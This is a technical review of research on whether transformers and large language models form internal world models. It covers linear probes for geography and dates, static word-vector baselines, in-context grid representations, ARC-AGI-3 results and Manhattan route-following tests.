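Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, train a transformer together with a small extra network that predicts the transformer's next final-layer activations from its current ones and the next token. They prove that if these predictions are perfect and the next-token probabilities are correct, the activations contain all the information from earlier tokens that is needed to predict later ones. This is because one could then generate the rest of the sequence from the activations alone, by alternately choosing a token and updating them. The method gives the transformer some of a recurrent network's bias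 towards carrying a compact state, and the extra network is not needed after training.

On Manhattan routes, two routes to the same place led to identical continuations in 71% of cases with the new target, up from 65%. The new target also cut the number of dimensions the activations effectively used from 160 to 53, and raised the share of trips completed despite detours from 85% to 95%. Ordinary multi-token prediction did equally well on detours and reduced the number of dimensions almost as much, but it did less well on continuations. In language models with 1.3 billion weights, the new target raised average accuracy on standard tests only from 58.8% to 59.2% and made next-token prediction slightly worse.

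The choice of routes may matter more than either training target. Teoh and colleagues used random routes, and their ordinary transformer completed 85% of trips when random turns replaced 75% of its choices. Zhong and colleagues used shortest routes, and their transformer completed only 69% with detours at 1% of steps. The studies differ in other ways, but random routes include many more of the situations that a detour creates.

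### Training on states and training on observations

A more direct approach is to train the network to report the state of the world. *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (Gupta, Leslie and colleagues, 2025) does this with transformers that solve Rubik's Cubes. Each network receives a scrambled cube and must produce the moves that solve it, without seeing the cube after each move. Some networks learned only to predict good moves. Others also learned to predict the colour of every square after each move, either before learning to predict moves or at the same time. All the networks then went through reinforcement learning, with a reward for each cube they solved.

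Training on states made the cube easier to read with linear probes. It also made interventions more effective. When the researchers replaced the network's representation of one cube with that of another, the network more often chose a good move for the new cube. On the standard cube, networks trained only on moves solved 14.7% of scrambles before reinforcement learning and 16.9% after. Networks that learned states first improved from 23.5% to 27.9%, and those that learned states and moves together improved from 25.7% to 29.6%. Extra data cannot explain the advantage of joint training, because it used the same solutions as training on moves alone.

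Gupta and colleagues also varied the amount of training on states while keeping the later stages fixed. The more accurately probes could read the cube's state from a network, the more that network tended to gain from reinforcement learning, with a correlation of 0.80 for the small cube and 0.35 for the standard one. Excluding the networks with the least accurate representations raised the correlations to 0.94 and 0.84. More training on states did not always help when it left less data for learning moves. With the longest training, the best share of data to use on states was about one eighth.

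It is tempting to conclude that any agent would act better if it learned to predict its world. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, tested this with a language model that does household tasks in a text game, such as heating an apple. They rewarded it for predicting what it would see after each action. For comparison, they rewarded other copies for matching an observation from an unrelated moment, or gave them rewards at random:

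| Reward during training | Correct predictions | Tasks solved in one attempt | Tasks solved within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 46% | 11% | 56% |
| True next observation | 57% | 37% | 84% |
| Unrelated observation | 27% | 35% | 83% |
| Random | 53% | 30% | 87% |

Most of the improvement did not depend on learning to predict correctly. All the trained agents attempted fewer impossible actions and got stuck in loops less often. When Che and colleagues stopped giving the agents a list of possible actions, those trained on true observations solved 9% of tasks in one attempt, compared with 14–15% for the other two groups.

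The studies' results may differ because the cube solver must keep track of the cube internally, while the household agent receives a new description after every action. But Gupta and colleagues did not train a network on mismatched cubes, so they can't rule out that some of their gain came from the extra training signal. Their interventions make it likely that the representation itself also contributed.

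### Architecture at the scale of a language model

Most of these networks are small, and comparing architectures at the size of a useful language model is expensive. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion weights on up to 6 trillion tokens and compared it with Olmo 3, a transformer of nearly the same size. Three quarters of the hybrid's layers are recurrent layers from the DeltaNet family, with the negative eigenvalues that let them swap items in memory, and the rest use attention. A few training settings also differed, so the comparison is close but not exact.

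Smaller networks trained on artificial tasks showed why the combination might help. In one task, a program swaps the values of several variables, and the network must give the final value of one of them. The recurrent network and the hybrid stayed nearly perfect as the number of swaps grew, while the transformer's accuracy fell quickly. In another, the network must look up an item in a list, and the recurrent network failed on the longest lists. Only the hybrid remained reliable when a task combined the two, requiring the network to use a variable's final value to choose an item from the list.

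The large hybrid matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, with 49% fewer training tokens. On inputs of 64,000 tokens, it scored 76.9 against Olmo 3's 70.9 when both models used the same method to extend their context windows. But Merrill and colleagues did not look for representations of a changing state inside the large models, and exams like MMLU seldom require them. They argue that a more expressive architecture can learn more efficiently even on tasks that don't need its extra abilities. On code, where tracking variables should matter most, the hybrid scored 17.1 against the transformer's 19.6 after the main stage of training. It scored slightly higher than the transformer, at 32.9 against 32.1, only after further training on selected data.

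## Reading places, dates and events from large language models

The training text of a large language model describes a world with far more in it than an Othello board, and nobody can list everything a complete model of that world would contain. Researchers can still choose facts with known answers, such as where a city is or when someone died, and test whether a probe can read them from the language model's activations. Most of this work concerns state representations, often of facts that don't change.

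### A map from Llama 2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract "an actual map of the world" from Llama 2, a family of language models from Meta. They ran names such as "Los Angeles" and "Caspian Sea" through the model, recorded the activations at the last token of each name, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. They did the same with dates. On names held back from the probes' training, the version with 70 billion weights gave these results:

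| What the probe predicted | Names in the dataset | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.911 |
| Coordinates of places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.864 |
| Coordinates of places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.359 |
| Year of death of historical figures | 37,539 | 0.835 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.885 |
| Date of *New York Times* headlines | 28,389 | 0.746 |

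Probes with a hidden layer did hardly any better. Accuracy rose through the first half of the model's layers and then levelled off.

Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out that the map might come from the probe instead of the model. If the activations recorded only which country a place is in, the probe could learn a latitude and longitude for each country from its training examples and put every place near the middle of the right one. To test this, they left one country out of the training data and tested the probe on that country. They measured the error of each prediction as the share of other places that the probe put closer to the true location, which would be 0.5 by chance. The error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the country was left out. The probes tended to place a missing country in roughly the right direction from the others but at the wrong spot, which Gurnee and Tegmark call weak evidence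 that the model itself represents location.

### The same test on fixed word vectors

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated the analysis using static word vectors instead of a language model. Each vector is a fixed list of 300 numbers that summarises which other words a word tends to occur with. "Paris" has the same vector whether the text is about the city in France, the one in Texas or a person. Barenholtz represented each name by the average of its words' vectors and trained the same kind of probe on the same places and historical figures.

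Depending on the set of vectors, R² was between 0.50 and 0.59 for coordinates and between 0.42 and 0.57 for year of death. The Llama 2 models had reached 0.88 to 0.91 and 0.79 to 0.84, respectively. The words closest to the place names help explain the vectors' success. Names of places further east were closer to British spellings such as "organising" and "learnt", while names of places further west were closer to the American universities "ucla" and "purdue". Names of places further south were closer to "dengue" and "mozambican".

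The comparison applies Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's condition for a learned model, that no equally simple map leads to it from the data. They had suggested that the geography in Llama 2 might fail this condition. With Othello, the data to check are the moves in the network's input. A place name alone gives little information about latitude, so here the relevant data are the texts used to train the model. Static vectors are a crude summary of such texts. About half of the variation in the coordinates can be recovered from that summary, so recovering that much from Llama 2 is not evidence of more than word association.

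Barenholtz also averaged the vectors that the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 assigns to a name's tokens before its first layer. A probe on these averages did about as well as one on static vectors, so the rest of the accuracy of probes on Llama 2 must come from its layers.

### Countries and centuries

Most of that gain comes from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Guessing the average position of places in each place's true country would give an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Using only the century of a person's death would give an R² of almost 1. A high R² is therefore weak evidence that the probe can order places within a country, as a map should.

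To measure this finer order, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from both the predictions and the true coordinates, then correlated what was left. The calculation for centuries was the same:

| Representation of the name | R², latitude / longitude | Correlation within countries | R², year of death | Correlation within centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static vectors (GloVe) | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
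| Llama 2 7B, before the first layer | 0.53 / 0.60 | 0.10 / 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.05 |
| Llama 2 7B, best layer | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.35 / 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.12 |

Even Llama 2 orders places poorly within countries. When Barenholtz replaced each of its predictions with the average prediction for the place's true country, the R² rose to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude.

In one further analysis, Barenholtz removed from Llama 2's activations everything that a linear map could predict from a place's country, then trained a new probe on the remainder. Its predictions correlated with position within countries at 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, well above the original 0.35 and 0.23. When Barenholtz also removed what the static vectors could predict, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama 2 therefore holds more local geography than the ordinary probe detects, and simple word association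 accounts for only part of it.

Some of the gap between Llama 2 and the static vectors arises because an average of word vectors doesn't distinguish between places that share a name, such as Paris or Washington. Barenholtz avoided this problem by using *entity vectors*, each of which represents a single Wikipedia article. The vector summarises the words around links to that article and the other articles connected to it. On names that have an entity vector, these vectors reached an R² of 0.79 for both coordinates, compared with 0.89 and 0.90 for Llama 2 7B. For year of death, they reached 0.80 compared with 0.82, a difference within the margin of error.

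Llama 2 and the entity vectors have nearly equal R² values, but Llama 2 is much more precise. Half of its predictions fell within 758 km of the true location, compared with 2,448 km for the entity vectors. The entity vectors also have an advantage, because each one is already matched to a particular place, while Llama 2 has to infer which place a name refers to. Barenholtz treats the vectors as proof that fixed associations can carry this much information, not as a fair comparison with Llama 2.

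In a harder test, Barenholtz left one continent at a time out of the probes' training data. For every representation, the probes predicted the missing continent's coordinates less accurately than always guessing the average. When Barenholtz left out whole periods of history instead, Llama 2 did a little better than the static vectors, with an R² of 0.19 against values below zero. If the model stores a world map in some form, a linear probe trained on some continents can't use it to locate places on another.

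Barenholtz does not conclude that language models lack world models. Llama 2's advantage might come from a richer record of word associations or from something different in kind, and the comparison can't fully separate the two. The comparison also includes no model larger than 7 billion parameters and no experiments that change the activations.

### Pain and emotion

The same control applies to claims about inner states. In September 2026, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg reported a "pain axis" in 25 language models, a direction in the activations that separates sentences about pain from sentences about fear, sadness or harmless sensations. Barenholtz applied their method to averaged static word vectors. The resulting direction ranked a random pain sentence above a random control sentence 85–88% of the time, compared with 91–100% for the directions from the language models and 73% for a keyword count.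 The static direction was weaker at separating pain from intense positive experiences, scoring 66–71%, whereas the language models' directions separated the two in every model. This second comparison is better evidence for a pain axis in the models than the original separation is.

Researchers at Anthropic found directions for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 using stories written under instructions never to name the emotion. Those stories are not public, so Barenholtz used 709 stories that an independent replication generated with the same instructions. With averaged word vectors, Barenholtz identified the correct emotion out of twelve for 41–51% of new stories, compared with 8% by guessing. A story about a man who has lost his job and his wife and is about to be arrested conveys despair through its vocabulary, even without the word "despair". Both original studies also changed the models'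 behaviour by intervening on these directions, and the results from static vectors do not bear on that evidence.

### Plausible and impossible events

An average of word vectors ignores word order, so it represents "the teacher bought the laptop" and "the laptop bought the teacher" identically. A language model that distinguishes them must use more than this average. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) used such pairs to test whether models represent how possible an event is. They used four categories, illustrated here by ways to chill a drink: with ice (probable), with snow (improbable), with fire (impossible) and with yesterday (inconceivable).

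For every two categories, the researchers took pairs of nearly identical sentences, subtracted the activations at one sentence's full stop from those at the other's, and averaged the differences. To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence's activations lay further along the resulting direction. In models with at least 2 billion weights, these directions reliably sorted the reordered sentences. They also sorted pairs in which word associations were designed to mislead. For example, "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" makes no sense but contains related words, while the same sentence with "traveler" instead of "microscope" is merely odd. Comparing the probabilities that a model gives the two sentences, an obvious alternative, systematically produces the wrong answer on pairs like this.

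Lepori and colleagues then used the directions to predict what share of people would call an event possible. Their examples from the model Gemma 2 9B include:

| Event | People who said "possible" | Predicted from activations | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| Clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| Stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| Stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

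Richer word statistics could still explain some of this. A network might learn from text that the subject of "bought" is nearly always a person, which would be enough to explain the result for the teacher and the laptop. Such statistics would less easily explain the result for the sleepless days and years, since those sentences differ only in a unit of time.

Lepori and colleagues also added the directions to the activations of two small models while the models were generating text. Gemma 2 2B normally continued "Someone fed the child with a" with "spoon" or "bottle of milk". When the researchers pushed its activations towards the impossible, it produced "new song" and "video game". They call this evidence preliminary, and they did not compare the results with those from random directions, which might also have made the text stranger.

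### Who lives where

To understand a passage about several people, a model must also represent which facts apply to which person. For example, "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru" contains the same words if the countries are swapped. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, showed that linear probes on two earlier models could read the current properties and relations of things in a text. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built probes that return whole statements, such as LivesIn(Alice, Laos).

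Feng and colleagues first use linear probes to identify the names, countries, occupations and foods in a passage. The second stage pairs these up using directions in the activations that record which ones belong together. To find the directions, they took a passage about two people and shifted the activations until the model could only guess who lived where. They then calculated which joint changes to a name and a country would restore the right answers. Fifty directions out of 5,120 were enough. When they swapped two names' activations along these directions in passages about three people, the model answered as if those two people had exchanged countries. The model therefore uses this information, so the evidence for the probe's pairings is causal as well as correlational.

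Each test passage contained six facts about two people. Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple template sentences and then tested them on short stories and Spanish translations:

| Passage | All six facts right, probe | All six facts right, asking the model |
|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 97% | 100% |
| Short stories | 55% | 93% |
| Stories in Spanish | 26% | 40% |
| Templates after "Always answer the opposite" | 98% | 7% |

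Asking the model worked better than probing it, except when it was instructed to give wrong answers. The probes could still recover the facts in that case, so the instruction had changed the model's answers without erasing its record of the passage. Feng and colleagues also fine-tuned the model to give wrong answers to questions about Spanish passages. None of its answers were then right, but the probes' output still overlapped with the true facts, scoring 0.68 (down from 0.78) on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

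This is a record of facts that the text states outright, in a world with four kinds of item. The pairing directions partly reflect the order in which people and their attributes appear. With three people, the probe's measure did not clearly separate the second from the third.

### Changing a date or a position

Gurnee and Tegmark made a first attempt to test whether Llama 2 uses the dates that their probes read. They took one unit whose activity tracked release dates and fixed it at a series of values while the model completed sentences saying that a famous work "was written in 19". The predicted decade changed for all three works they tried, a song, a film and a book.

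Modell (2026) extended this work in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, using the same data on songs, films and books. A linear probe fits a single straight direction, but a model may encode dates along a curve that bends through several dimensions. Modell fitted such a curve to Llama 2 7B and added points on it to the activations at the end of a work's title. This made the model more likely to give a release year near the target for 1,400 works and every target year from 1950 to 2019, though the effect varied a lot with the target year.

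The edits worked best at layer 8 or 14, depending on the work's decade, and had no effect from layer 20 onwards, although probes can read dates from those layers about as well as from the middle ones. By then, the model has probably copied the date from the title to later tokens, so the date still stored at the title no longer affects the output, much as in the last layers of Othello-GPT.

Results for spatial relations have been mixed. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) describes edits meant to move one object relative to another. They changed the model's answer as intended in all 100 attempts for "above", "below" and "left", but in only 62 for "in front" and 5 for "behind". The edits were made at the final token, just before the answer, so some successes may have come from making a word such as "left" more likely rather than from moving an object on an internal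 map.

Even a successful edit does not necessarily show that a language model has a world model. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested models on openings such as "In 1960 there", which calls for "was", and found the year at which their preferred verb changed from past tense to present or future. In 13 models, that year was on average within 0.85 years of the end of the training data. In OLMo 2 7B, the paper identified a single direction that carries the information, and replacing its value with the value from another year changed the tense to match.

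A simple count of how often each year appears in a sentence with each tense closely matched the model's pattern. So although the direction passes the test of use, it might reflect only word association. The model also has at least one other representation of the present. When van Adrichem and colleagues stated a different current year in the prompt, models gave that year in 94.6% of cases when asked directly, but shifted their verb tenses to match it in only 1.7%.

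### What probing alone can establish

A successful probe shows only that information can be extracted from a network. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares a probe to a device that reads the ripples on a pond. If someone throws in block letters that spell a word, a good enough decoder might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would say that the pond represents it. Researchers also need a baseline, such as static vectors, to attribute the information to the network's own computation, and an intervention to show that the network uses it.

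A language model, like some of the Othello networks, may not use information that a probe can read from it. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, studied how models choose between sentence structures. Editing the signal for a verb's bias toward a particular structure shifted the model's choices. The activations also encoded an error signal that could in principle have driven learning from examples in the prompt, but the model did not use it when producing text.

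A failed probe is also hard to interpret. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) studied passages in which objects move in and out of boxes. It found that Llama 3.1 70B's representation of the final token does not hold the contents of all the boxes, perhaps because a transformer can look them up in earlier tokens. A direction that works in one setting may also mislead in another. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), researchers pushed a model's activations along a direction that normally makes it answer "yes". On questions about chakras, this had opposite effects in an empty prompt and at the end of a long conversation.

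## Worlds described only in the prompt: represented but often unused

Llama 2 learned the locations of cities from its training text. A prompt can describe a world that appears in no training text, such as a company's private codebase or a newly invented game. The model's weights don't change while it processes the prompt, so any representation of that world has to form in the activations. In the experiments below, the activations hold a state representation of a fixed layout.

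### A grid of ordinary words

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed 16 common, unrelated words at random on a four-by-four grid. A smaller grid shows the idea:

```
apple   lamp    river
chair   moon    ticket
salt    piano   cloud
```

A random walk moves up, down or sideways across a grid of words, producing a list of the words it lands on: apple, lamp, moon, chair, salt, piano, cloud, ticket, river and so on. The model must predict the next word from this list alone, and the words' usual meanings don't help. After "moon", the valid answers are "lamp", "chair", "ticket" and "piano".

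Park and colleagues gave the language model Llama 3.1 8B walks on the larger grid. They averaged the activations for each word over its recent occurrences and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. As the walk grew longer, the points came to form a grid, with neighbouring words side by side. When the researchers put words on a ring instead, "apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer, as their meanings would suggest, but by layer 26 they were on opposite sides, as on the ring.

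The model still represents the words' usual meanings. When the ring was made of shuffled days of the week, the two main directions in the model's representations still showed the normal order, and the new order appeared in the third and fourth directions. Even so, the model predicted according to the new order once it had seen enough examples.

Park and colleagues also tested whether the grid affects the model's predictions. They changed the activations for the last word in the walk so that its position along the two main directions matched another word's. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word 57% of the time, compared with 16–17% when they made no change or a random one. Matching three directions raised this to 68%. The grid positions therefore have some influence on the model's predictions, though Park and colleagues say they don't fully explain them.

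### Copying as a rival explanation

A model can predict the next word without a grid by finding where "moon" appeared earlier and copying what came after it. Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, argues that Llama 3.1 8B does this with two kinds of attention head. Previous-token heads record which word came before each word, and induction heads use those records to find what followed the current word earlier. The model normally gave valid next words a total probability of about 0.90. This fell to 0.40 when Arditi switched off the 32 strongest induction heads and to 0.30 without the 32 strongest previous-token heads, but only to 0.85 without 32 other heads chosen at random.

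The grid in the activations could be a by-product of this copying. Each word in the walk follows one of its neighbours, so a head that mixes in the previous word always mixes in a neighbour. Arditi assigned random lists of numbers to 16 words, added to each word's list the average of its neighbours' lists, and plotted the result. A clear grid appeared, though no model was involved. In Llama, switching off the previous-token heads broke up the grid. Switching off the induction heads made the predictions much worse but left the grid intact, so the grid alone was not enough to predict well. Arditi acknowledges that mixing does not explain why the grid appears only after a long walk, since the previous-token heads are active from the start.

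Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that the model copies from the prompt and also represents the layout. They mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring that used the same words, and found both layouts in the activations, along separate directions. In prompts that contained only the ring, adding the average difference between grid and ring activations moved the predictions 45% of the way towards the grid. Adding random directions had almost no effect. But the edit worked much less well on individual steps that the prompt had not shown, where a map should be most useful.

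### Asking a model to use the grid

A model can predict the next word by copying, so a better test requires something that the walk never shows directly. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a test, called *adaptive world modelling*. After the walk, the prompt gives pairs of words that follow a rule, then the first word of a new pair for the model to complete. On the small grid above, the pairs could be "apple → salt" and "lamp → piano", followed by "river → ?". The rule is "two steps down", so the answer is "cloud". "River" and "cloud" are not neighbours, so one never directly follows the other in the walk.

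Lepori and colleagues tested OLMo 2 13B and three sizes of Gemma 3, with 4, 12 and 27 billion weights. They arranged words in four-by-four and five-by-five grids and in lines of 16 or 25, with 1,000 random arrangements for each condition. For each model and layout, they chose the walk length at which the activations best matched the layout. Accuracy on the four-by-four grid was only about 40% for both one and two steps down.

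Even 40% may overstate how well models do this, because shortcuts can score almost as high. For one step down, naming a random neighbour from the walk would be right 33% of the time. For two steps down, a model could rule out words already used in the prompt's example pairs. A four-by-four grid has only eight such pairs, which use each of the 16 words once. The prompt shows six pairs and asks about a thirteenth word, so three candidates remain and a guess has a one-in-three chance of being right.

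### Failure to represent and failure to use

A model might give a wrong answer because it hasn't learned the layout, hasn't worked out the rule, or has learned the layout but doesn't use it. Lepori and colleagues tried to tell these causes apart.

The researchers tested whether the models represented the layout by measuring whether neighbouring words had similar activations and whether distances between activations matched distances on the grid. To test whether the models could apply the rule, they gave them each word's coordinates along with the example pairs. Accuracy rose sharply, to more than 75% for some models on the four-by-four grid, so difficulty with the rule could not fully explain the failures. The same words' activations matched the grid less well in the example pairs, where the model had to use the layout, than in the walk.

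A simpler experiment showed a similar gap. The model reliably continued the walk with a valid word when the walk formed the beginning of its own reply. It often failed when the walk was in the user's message and it had to begin a new reply, even though its activations matched the layout at least as well in this case.

Lepori and colleagues conclude that the learned layouts are largely inert, meaning that they can be decoded but the model does not use them. They judge this task by task, so a representation can be used in one task and inert in another. They did not edit the activations, so their evidence for inertness is indirect. Arditi's account also suggests another reading of their results, in which the grid is only a by-product of mixing neighbouring words and the model may never have had a map it could use for other tasks.

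### Models that reason in writing

Lepori and colleagues gave GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash the same task with longer walks. These models write out a chain of thought, which gives them extra steps of computation. In principle, they could use it to list each word's neighbours and rebuild the grid. Some did fairly well on lines, but accuracy collapsed on grids.

Both Gemini models were nearly perfect when given the coordinates, so they too could learn the rule. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they usually mentioned a grid of the right size, though they could pass this test without placing any words correctly. Telling the models the grid's size, and that the pairs linked positions on it, improved accuracy but not to 100%. The researchers couldn't read these models' activations, so the collapse may reflect a failure to form a complete layout as much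 as a failure to use one.

Written reasoning did not consistently help. Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes did much better when the researchers turned its reasoning off, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse when they limited its reasoning to 128 tokens.

### Demonstrations from other worlds

Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, found that solved examples help models use a world described only in the prompt. Each demonstration contains a walk through a grid of fruit names, pairs of names that follow the rule "two steps right", and a question with its answer. Every demonstration arranges the names differently, so none reveals the layout in the final question. Adding demonstrations, up to 32, raised accuracy in nine models from seven families. Demonstrations on grids of a different shape from the one in the question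 also helped.

The researchers trained probes to tell which words were neighbours in the final walk, then erased the directions that the probes used. For comparison, they erased the same number of random directions. The results for Qwen3 4B on the four-by-four grid were:

| Measure | No demonstrations | 16 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Probe score for neighbours, middle layer (0.5 is guessing) | 0.78 | 0.76 |
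| Typical fall in the right answer's probability, grid erased | 11% | 10% |
| Typical fall in the right answer's probability, random directions erased | 20% | 5% |

Demonstrations did not make the layout easier to decode, but they changed the directions that encoded it. Matsutani and colleagues measured how far the probes' directions overlapped, from 0 for perpendicular to 1 for identical. In the last layer, the overlap between prompts with no demonstrations and prompts with 16 was 0.19. Between 16 and 32 demonstrations it was 0.88, so the directions had nearly stopped changing. The words kept almost the same positions relative to one another throughout. The words in the rule's example pairs also matched the grid better, which reverses some of the fading that Lepori and colleagues found.

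Matsutani and colleagues suggest that later layers can read the map more easily from its new directions. The erasure results give this some support, but less than is implied by the claim that erasing the map does more damage after demonstrations. In the table, erasing the grid did about as much damage with demonstrations as without them, while erasing random directions did much less damage with them. The same was broadly true across three Qwen3 models and five layouts. With demonstrations, damage from random erasure fell in all 15 combinations, while damage from erasing the grid rose in only eight. The grid did matter more relative to the random directions. Erasing the grid did more damage than erasing random directions in one combination without demonstrations and in nine with 16 demonstrations. The erasure was also incomplete, as new probes on Qwen3 4B's middle layer still scored about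 0.7 afterwards.

Demonstrations also teach models to eliminate words that have already appeared, and Matsutani and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to this. When they shuffled the final walk, which destroys the information about neighbours, the Qwen3 models did almost as well. Elimination was only part of the explanation, because when the models chose one of the three remaining words, they were right more often than the one time in three expected from guessing.

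Newer commercial models seem to rely more on the layout. GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus did clearly worse when the walk was shuffled. With 32 demonstrations and its written reasoning turned off, GPT-6.1-Terra got more than 80% of answers right. These models provide the best behavioural evidence that models use the layout, but the researchers could not read their activations. The evidence that the map moves comes from other models, which improved largely by elimination.

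### Puzzles, websites and Othello

Matsutani and colleagues also tried demonstrations on four less artificial tests, and scores rose with the number of demonstrations on all of them. They used 400 puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and 120 from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. The web-agent test used 177 tasks with 1,373 steps, on websites that did not appear in the demonstrations. The Othello test used 300 positions. For each, the model received a list of moves without being told the game, and had to give a legal next move.

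It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from better use of world representations. On the ARC puzzles, the researchers counted correct squares because fully correct answers were rare, and copying the input grid gets 51% of squares right on ARC-AGI-1 and 57% on ARC-AGI-2. In Othello, a random empty square is a legal move 41% of the time, compared with 16% for a random square on the whole board, so a model can improve a lot by learning not to repeat moves. The researchers did not erase any representations on these tasks.

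### Unfamiliar codebases and tools

A software agent faces a similar problem when it reads an unfamiliar codebase or tries a new tool. It may correctly repeat how one function calls another, because that is in the files it has read, but fail to work out what a change would do several calls away. Questions whose answers appear in the files would not reveal this weakness. The grid experiments suggest that writing out the structure and showing the agent similar jobs completed in other codebases could help. Real code is easier than a random grid in one respect, because its names and conventions usually have their ordinary meanings.

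Recent results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions, also suggest that it helps to write the structure down. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that these models often identified what an action had changed but did not turn it into a general rule. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports a large gain from letting GPT-5.6 keep its earlier reasoning and condense its history. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, check it against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. With the same weights but an explicit transition model outside its activations, GPT-5.6 Sol improved its score on the public games from 13% to 95%, with a second attempt at games where it had scored below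 80%.

GPT-6 Astra, a later model, scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one called a provider adapter, according to EconoTimes (October 2026). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that once frontier models work out a game's mechanics, they generally need about as many actions as a person. Current models can therefore learn the rules of an unfamiliar world and act on them, at least when they can experiment and keep notes. The games don't test whether a model could do the same from its activations alone.

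## Behavioural tests: street maps, chess, mazes and simulated text worlds

Outside researchers can seldom read a commercial model's activations, but they can test any model's behaviour. The hard part is finding situations where a system with an accurate world model would respond differently from one that relies on shortcuts. Most of these tests involve a state representation and a transition model together, because the right answer depends on both the current state and how an action changes it.

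### Taxi routes through Manhattan

The best-known test of this kind uses New York taxi rides. Vafa and colleagues took the rides' pick-up and drop-off points and generated routes between them on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained transformers on these routes, each written as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions, without showing them the map. Given new pairs of start and destination, the networks produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time. A network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

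The researchers then scored separately the two requirements in their definition of a recovered world. *Sequence compression* checks whether a network allows the same continuations after different routes to the same place. A pair of routes fails if the network allows any tested continuation after one route but not the other.

*Sequence distinction* checks whether a network tells different places apart. Suppose a car at one corner can go north and then east, while a car at another corner can go north but then only west. The continuation "north, east" separates the two corners. *Recall* is the share of such continuations that the network allows from the first corner but not from the second. *Precision* is the share of the continuations the network allows only from the first corner that also separate the two corners on the real map.

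Vafa and colleagues compared three kinds of training route: shortest routes, shortest routes on maps with randomly altered street lengths (to imitate traffic), and random walks.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Location read by probe | Same place treated alike | Different places: precision | Different places: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
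| Shortest, altered lengths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The networks score about the same on the older tests, shown in the first two columns of figures, but the one trained on random walks does much better on the new measures. Random walks include many turns that a sensible driver would not take.

The random-walk network also had 1.5 billion weights and 4.7 billion training tokens, compared with 89 million weights and 120 million tokens for the shortest-route network. But the network trained with altered street lengths also had 1.5 billion weights, trained on 1.7 billion tokens, and did about as badly as the shortest-route network. The variety of routes therefore probably matters more than network size.

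The compression scores may make the networks look more inconsistent than they are. A turn counts as allowed if its probability is above 1%, so a pair of routes fails the test if a turn has a probability of 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after the other. Such a small difference would rarely affect a trip.

### Impossible streets and detours

Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map implied by the network's outputs, using routes it generated between 6,400 random pairs of start and destination. Their program kept the real intersections and added a false street only when it could not explain a route otherwise. The resulting map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. For comparison, the researchers reconstructed a map from correct routes in which they had changed turns at random, as often as the network made errors. This map was much closer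 to the real one, so random errors alone do not explain the false streets in the network's map.

They also tested detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with another legal one, chosen at random. The table gives the share of trips that were still valid:

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
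| Shortest, altered lengths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

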